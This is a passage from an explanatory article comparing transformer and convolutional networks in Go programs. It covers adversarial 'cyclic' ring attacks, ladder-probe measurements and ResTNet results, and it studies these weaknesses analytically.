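With enough search, the transformer program still became the first of its kind to reach professional level. Tseng and colleagues estimate its Elo rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest human rating ever reached (3,877), and at 3,974 with 65,536. A slightly weaker version, which split 65,536 visits among 64 parallel threads, rose to ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals. In the game it lost, it misplayed a notoriously difficult corner opening, as early versions of KataGo had. The professional agreed to avoid that opening in the next game.

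The original ring adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer program at 512 visits, close to its results against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the transformer for 409 processor-days. The retrained adversary won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits, where the transformer is probably stronger than any human in ordinary play.

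The retrained adversary still captured rings, usually in the middle of a crowded board and with small groups inside them. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu confirmed that this was another cyclic attack and doubted that the variant an adversary ends up using means much. Pelrine also beat the 64-thread version with a cyclic attack of his own, and found this easier than copying the attacks on KataGo. He gave his surrounding stones plenty of liberties, so the program would have had to detect the danger early.

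The retrained adversary also did very well against the convolutional comparison network. This suggests that both networks share the weakness, and that the adversary is not just exploiting an oddity of the program it was trained against.

A pair of positions on an 11 by 11 board supports this more directly. Black is winning in both, and the only difference is one stone, which closes the ring in one position and breaks it in the other. With 512 visits, the transformer program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 percent when the ring was closed and 1.7 percent when it was broken. Wu's edited positions had produced the same contrast in convolutional networks. More search soon helped on this small board, where 2,048 visits lowered the estimate for the closed ring to 6.5 percent.

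Tseng and colleagues doubt that adding a few layers to the current 16 would make a difference, though they don't rule out a much deeper transformer or another design. If 16 layers were too few for such a global judgement, smaller boards should help, because their rings are shorter. But the retrained adversary also won on 13 by 13 boards, and the misjudged 11 by 11 position is smaller still.

The strong version of the hypothesis is therefore wrong for rings, because a network can misjudge them without a stack of convolutions passing information between neighbouring points. Whether the transformer makes the error through the same mechanism is unknown, because nobody has compared the internals of the two kinds of network.

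The same experiment slightly supports the weak version. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger, but the convolutional one did so at a lower playing strength. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers may be marginally more robust. The transformer program took little computing to train. Including the training it inherited, the adversary took more than four times as much, so the 78 percent result shows that the weakness exists but not that it can be exploited with little computing.

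### Mixing the two kinds of block

ResTNet, designed by Ju and colleagues, keeps most of the convolutions and places attention blocks between them. Each point of the board is a separate token, so the network can alternate between the two kinds of block without merging neighbouring points.

They first compared arrangements of six blocks on 9 by 9 boards. Each network played 2,000 games against four KataGo networks, with two seconds per move. Six residual blocks won 54.6 percent of games and six attention blocks won 39.9 percent. The best arrangement, two residual blocks followed by one attention block, repeated once, won 60.8 percent. Moving an attention block to the start lowered this to 43.9 percent, perhaps because the network needs to recognise local shapes before it can usefully compare distant ones. The time limit also put the attention-only network at a disadvantage, since it took 8.1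 milliseconds per position, compared with 3.1 for the convolutional one.

For the full-sized board, Ju and colleagues trained two 10-block networks on a million games between strong amateurs. One has only residual blocks, and the other has seven residual blocks and three attention blocks.

| Measure | Residual blocks only | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ladders the probe judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |
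| Average squared error on who owns the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games lost to the ring adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Win rate against four KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

### What the ladder probe measured

The ladder figures come from a probe added to each frozen network. Ju and colleagues trained the probe on about 1.66 million ladders from human games to output 1 if the fleeing group escapes and −1 if it doesn't, and tested it on 166,500 others. The group escapes in half of the ladders in the collection, so always giving the same answer would score 50 percent.

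An output above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the group escapes, and an output below −0.5 counts as a prediction that it is captured. Anything in between counts as wrong. For a group that escapes, an output of 0.4 therefore scores the same as an output of −1, and a probe whose outputs all fell between −0.5 and 0.5 would score zero.

This makes the 59.15 percent hard to interpret. The probe might have given a clear answer for every ladder and been right only slightly more often than chance. It might also have given a clear answer for 70 percent of the ladders and been right on 84.5 percent of those, which would produce the same score. ResTNet's gain of nearly 21 points could likewise come from more accurate answers, clear answers on more ladders, or both. Scoring every output by its sign alone, and comparing the result with the published score, would separate the two effects.

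The gain is still large, and with so many test positions it can't be explained by chance. It supports the weak hypothesis for ladders, since the outcome of a ladder was easier to read off from the network with attention blocks than from the convolutional network trained on the same games. But the probe still gave a wrong or uncertain answer for about 33,000 test ladders. A probe also can't show that the network uses the information when it chooses a move. The test of ELF OpenGo was closer to measuring play because it counted wrong moves.

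Ju and colleagues also mapped the attention weights. In one example, three black stones can escape by connecting to a black stone far away on the left. At the point where the escape starts, one part of an attention block gives high weight to the three stones and to the distant one, as a useful shortcut across the board would. However, this is a single selected example, and nobody altered those weights to see whether the choice of move depended on them.

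### Rings from fixed starting positions

The ring tests use 24 games that the original adversary played against KataGo. An added output predicts the final owner of each point, from 1 for Black to −1 for White. A confident wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, while a prediction of 0, which favours neither side, has an error of 1. The convolutional network's average error was 2.58, so it was often confidently wrong. ResTNet's average of 1.07 is much better, but no better than always predicting 0. Its error ranged from almost 0 in one game to 3.19 in another, and was above 1 in 11 of the 24 games, compared with 20 for the convolutional network.

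Each network then played 720 games against the adversary, 30 from each of 24 starting positions that already contained a ring. ResTNet lost less often from every position. Its losses per position ranged from none of the 30 games to half of them.

General playing strength explains little of this. The difference in win rates corresponds to about 50 Elo points against the KataGo networks but about 350 against the adversary. The attention blocks seem to have helped with rings in particular.

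The convolutional network had learned from human games, yet it still misjudged most of the rings. After ruling out convolutions as a necessary cause of the error, Tseng and colleagues had considered self-play a likely remaining candidate, because a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions. But large rings are rare in human games too. Since the error has appeared in both a transformer trained by self-play and a convolutional network trained on human games, the scarcity of rings in the training data seems a more likely cause than either the network's design or self-play itself.

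### Why both results can hold

ResTNet's improvement and the transformer program's defeat come from different kinds of test. The adversary ResTNet faced had learned to beat KataGo and did not adapt to ResTNet. The positions were also fixed, so the adversary could not look for a kind of ring that ResTNet judged especially badly.

The transformer program lost only 2.5 percent of its games against the unadapted adversary, so testing only that adversary could have made attention look like a successful defence. Retraining the adversary, a stricter test that KataGo's own repairs had failed, raised the program's losses to 78 percent even though the program was searching 128 times as many positions per move.

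Ju and colleagues did not retrain an adversary against ResTNet. Training ResTNet by self-play might reduce its losses further, as they suggest, but self-play alone is unlikely to remove the weakness, because the transformer program learned entirely by self-play and still had it. The two studies also don't show whether mixing convolutions with attention works better than attention alone, because they used different training games, amounts of search and starting positions.

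### Transformers in KataGo

Transformers no longer look weaker than convolutional networks at Go. According to KataGo's update log, version 1.17.0, released on July 29, 2026, was the first to support transformer models, which were stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The project added the first transformers to its main training run on August 25. As of mid-September, the developers still thought training problems were limiting these networks, but the run's highest-rated network is now a transformer. The slow learning Tseng and colleagues saw was therefore not a fixed limit of attention in Go.

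Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks on ladders or rings, and the project's ratings can't stand in for one.

Wu's account of the remaining errors gives some reason to expect that transformers will make them too. In a conversation on the *All Things Go* podcast, published in edited form by Go Magic, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them. Races to capture can involve shared liberties, eyes of different sizes, kos and three or four groups at once, and training examples cannot cover every combination. A transformer that learns from examples would have to handle the same combinations, even if it needs fewer examples of each.

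KataGo's main run is a poor test of the architecture alone, because its training games include ring positions and its networks have traditionally received ladder results as input. For a fair comparison, researchers would train a convolutional network and a transformer to equal strength on the same games, without either aid. They could then test both on ladders with known outcomes and train a new adversary against each, using the same amount of computing.
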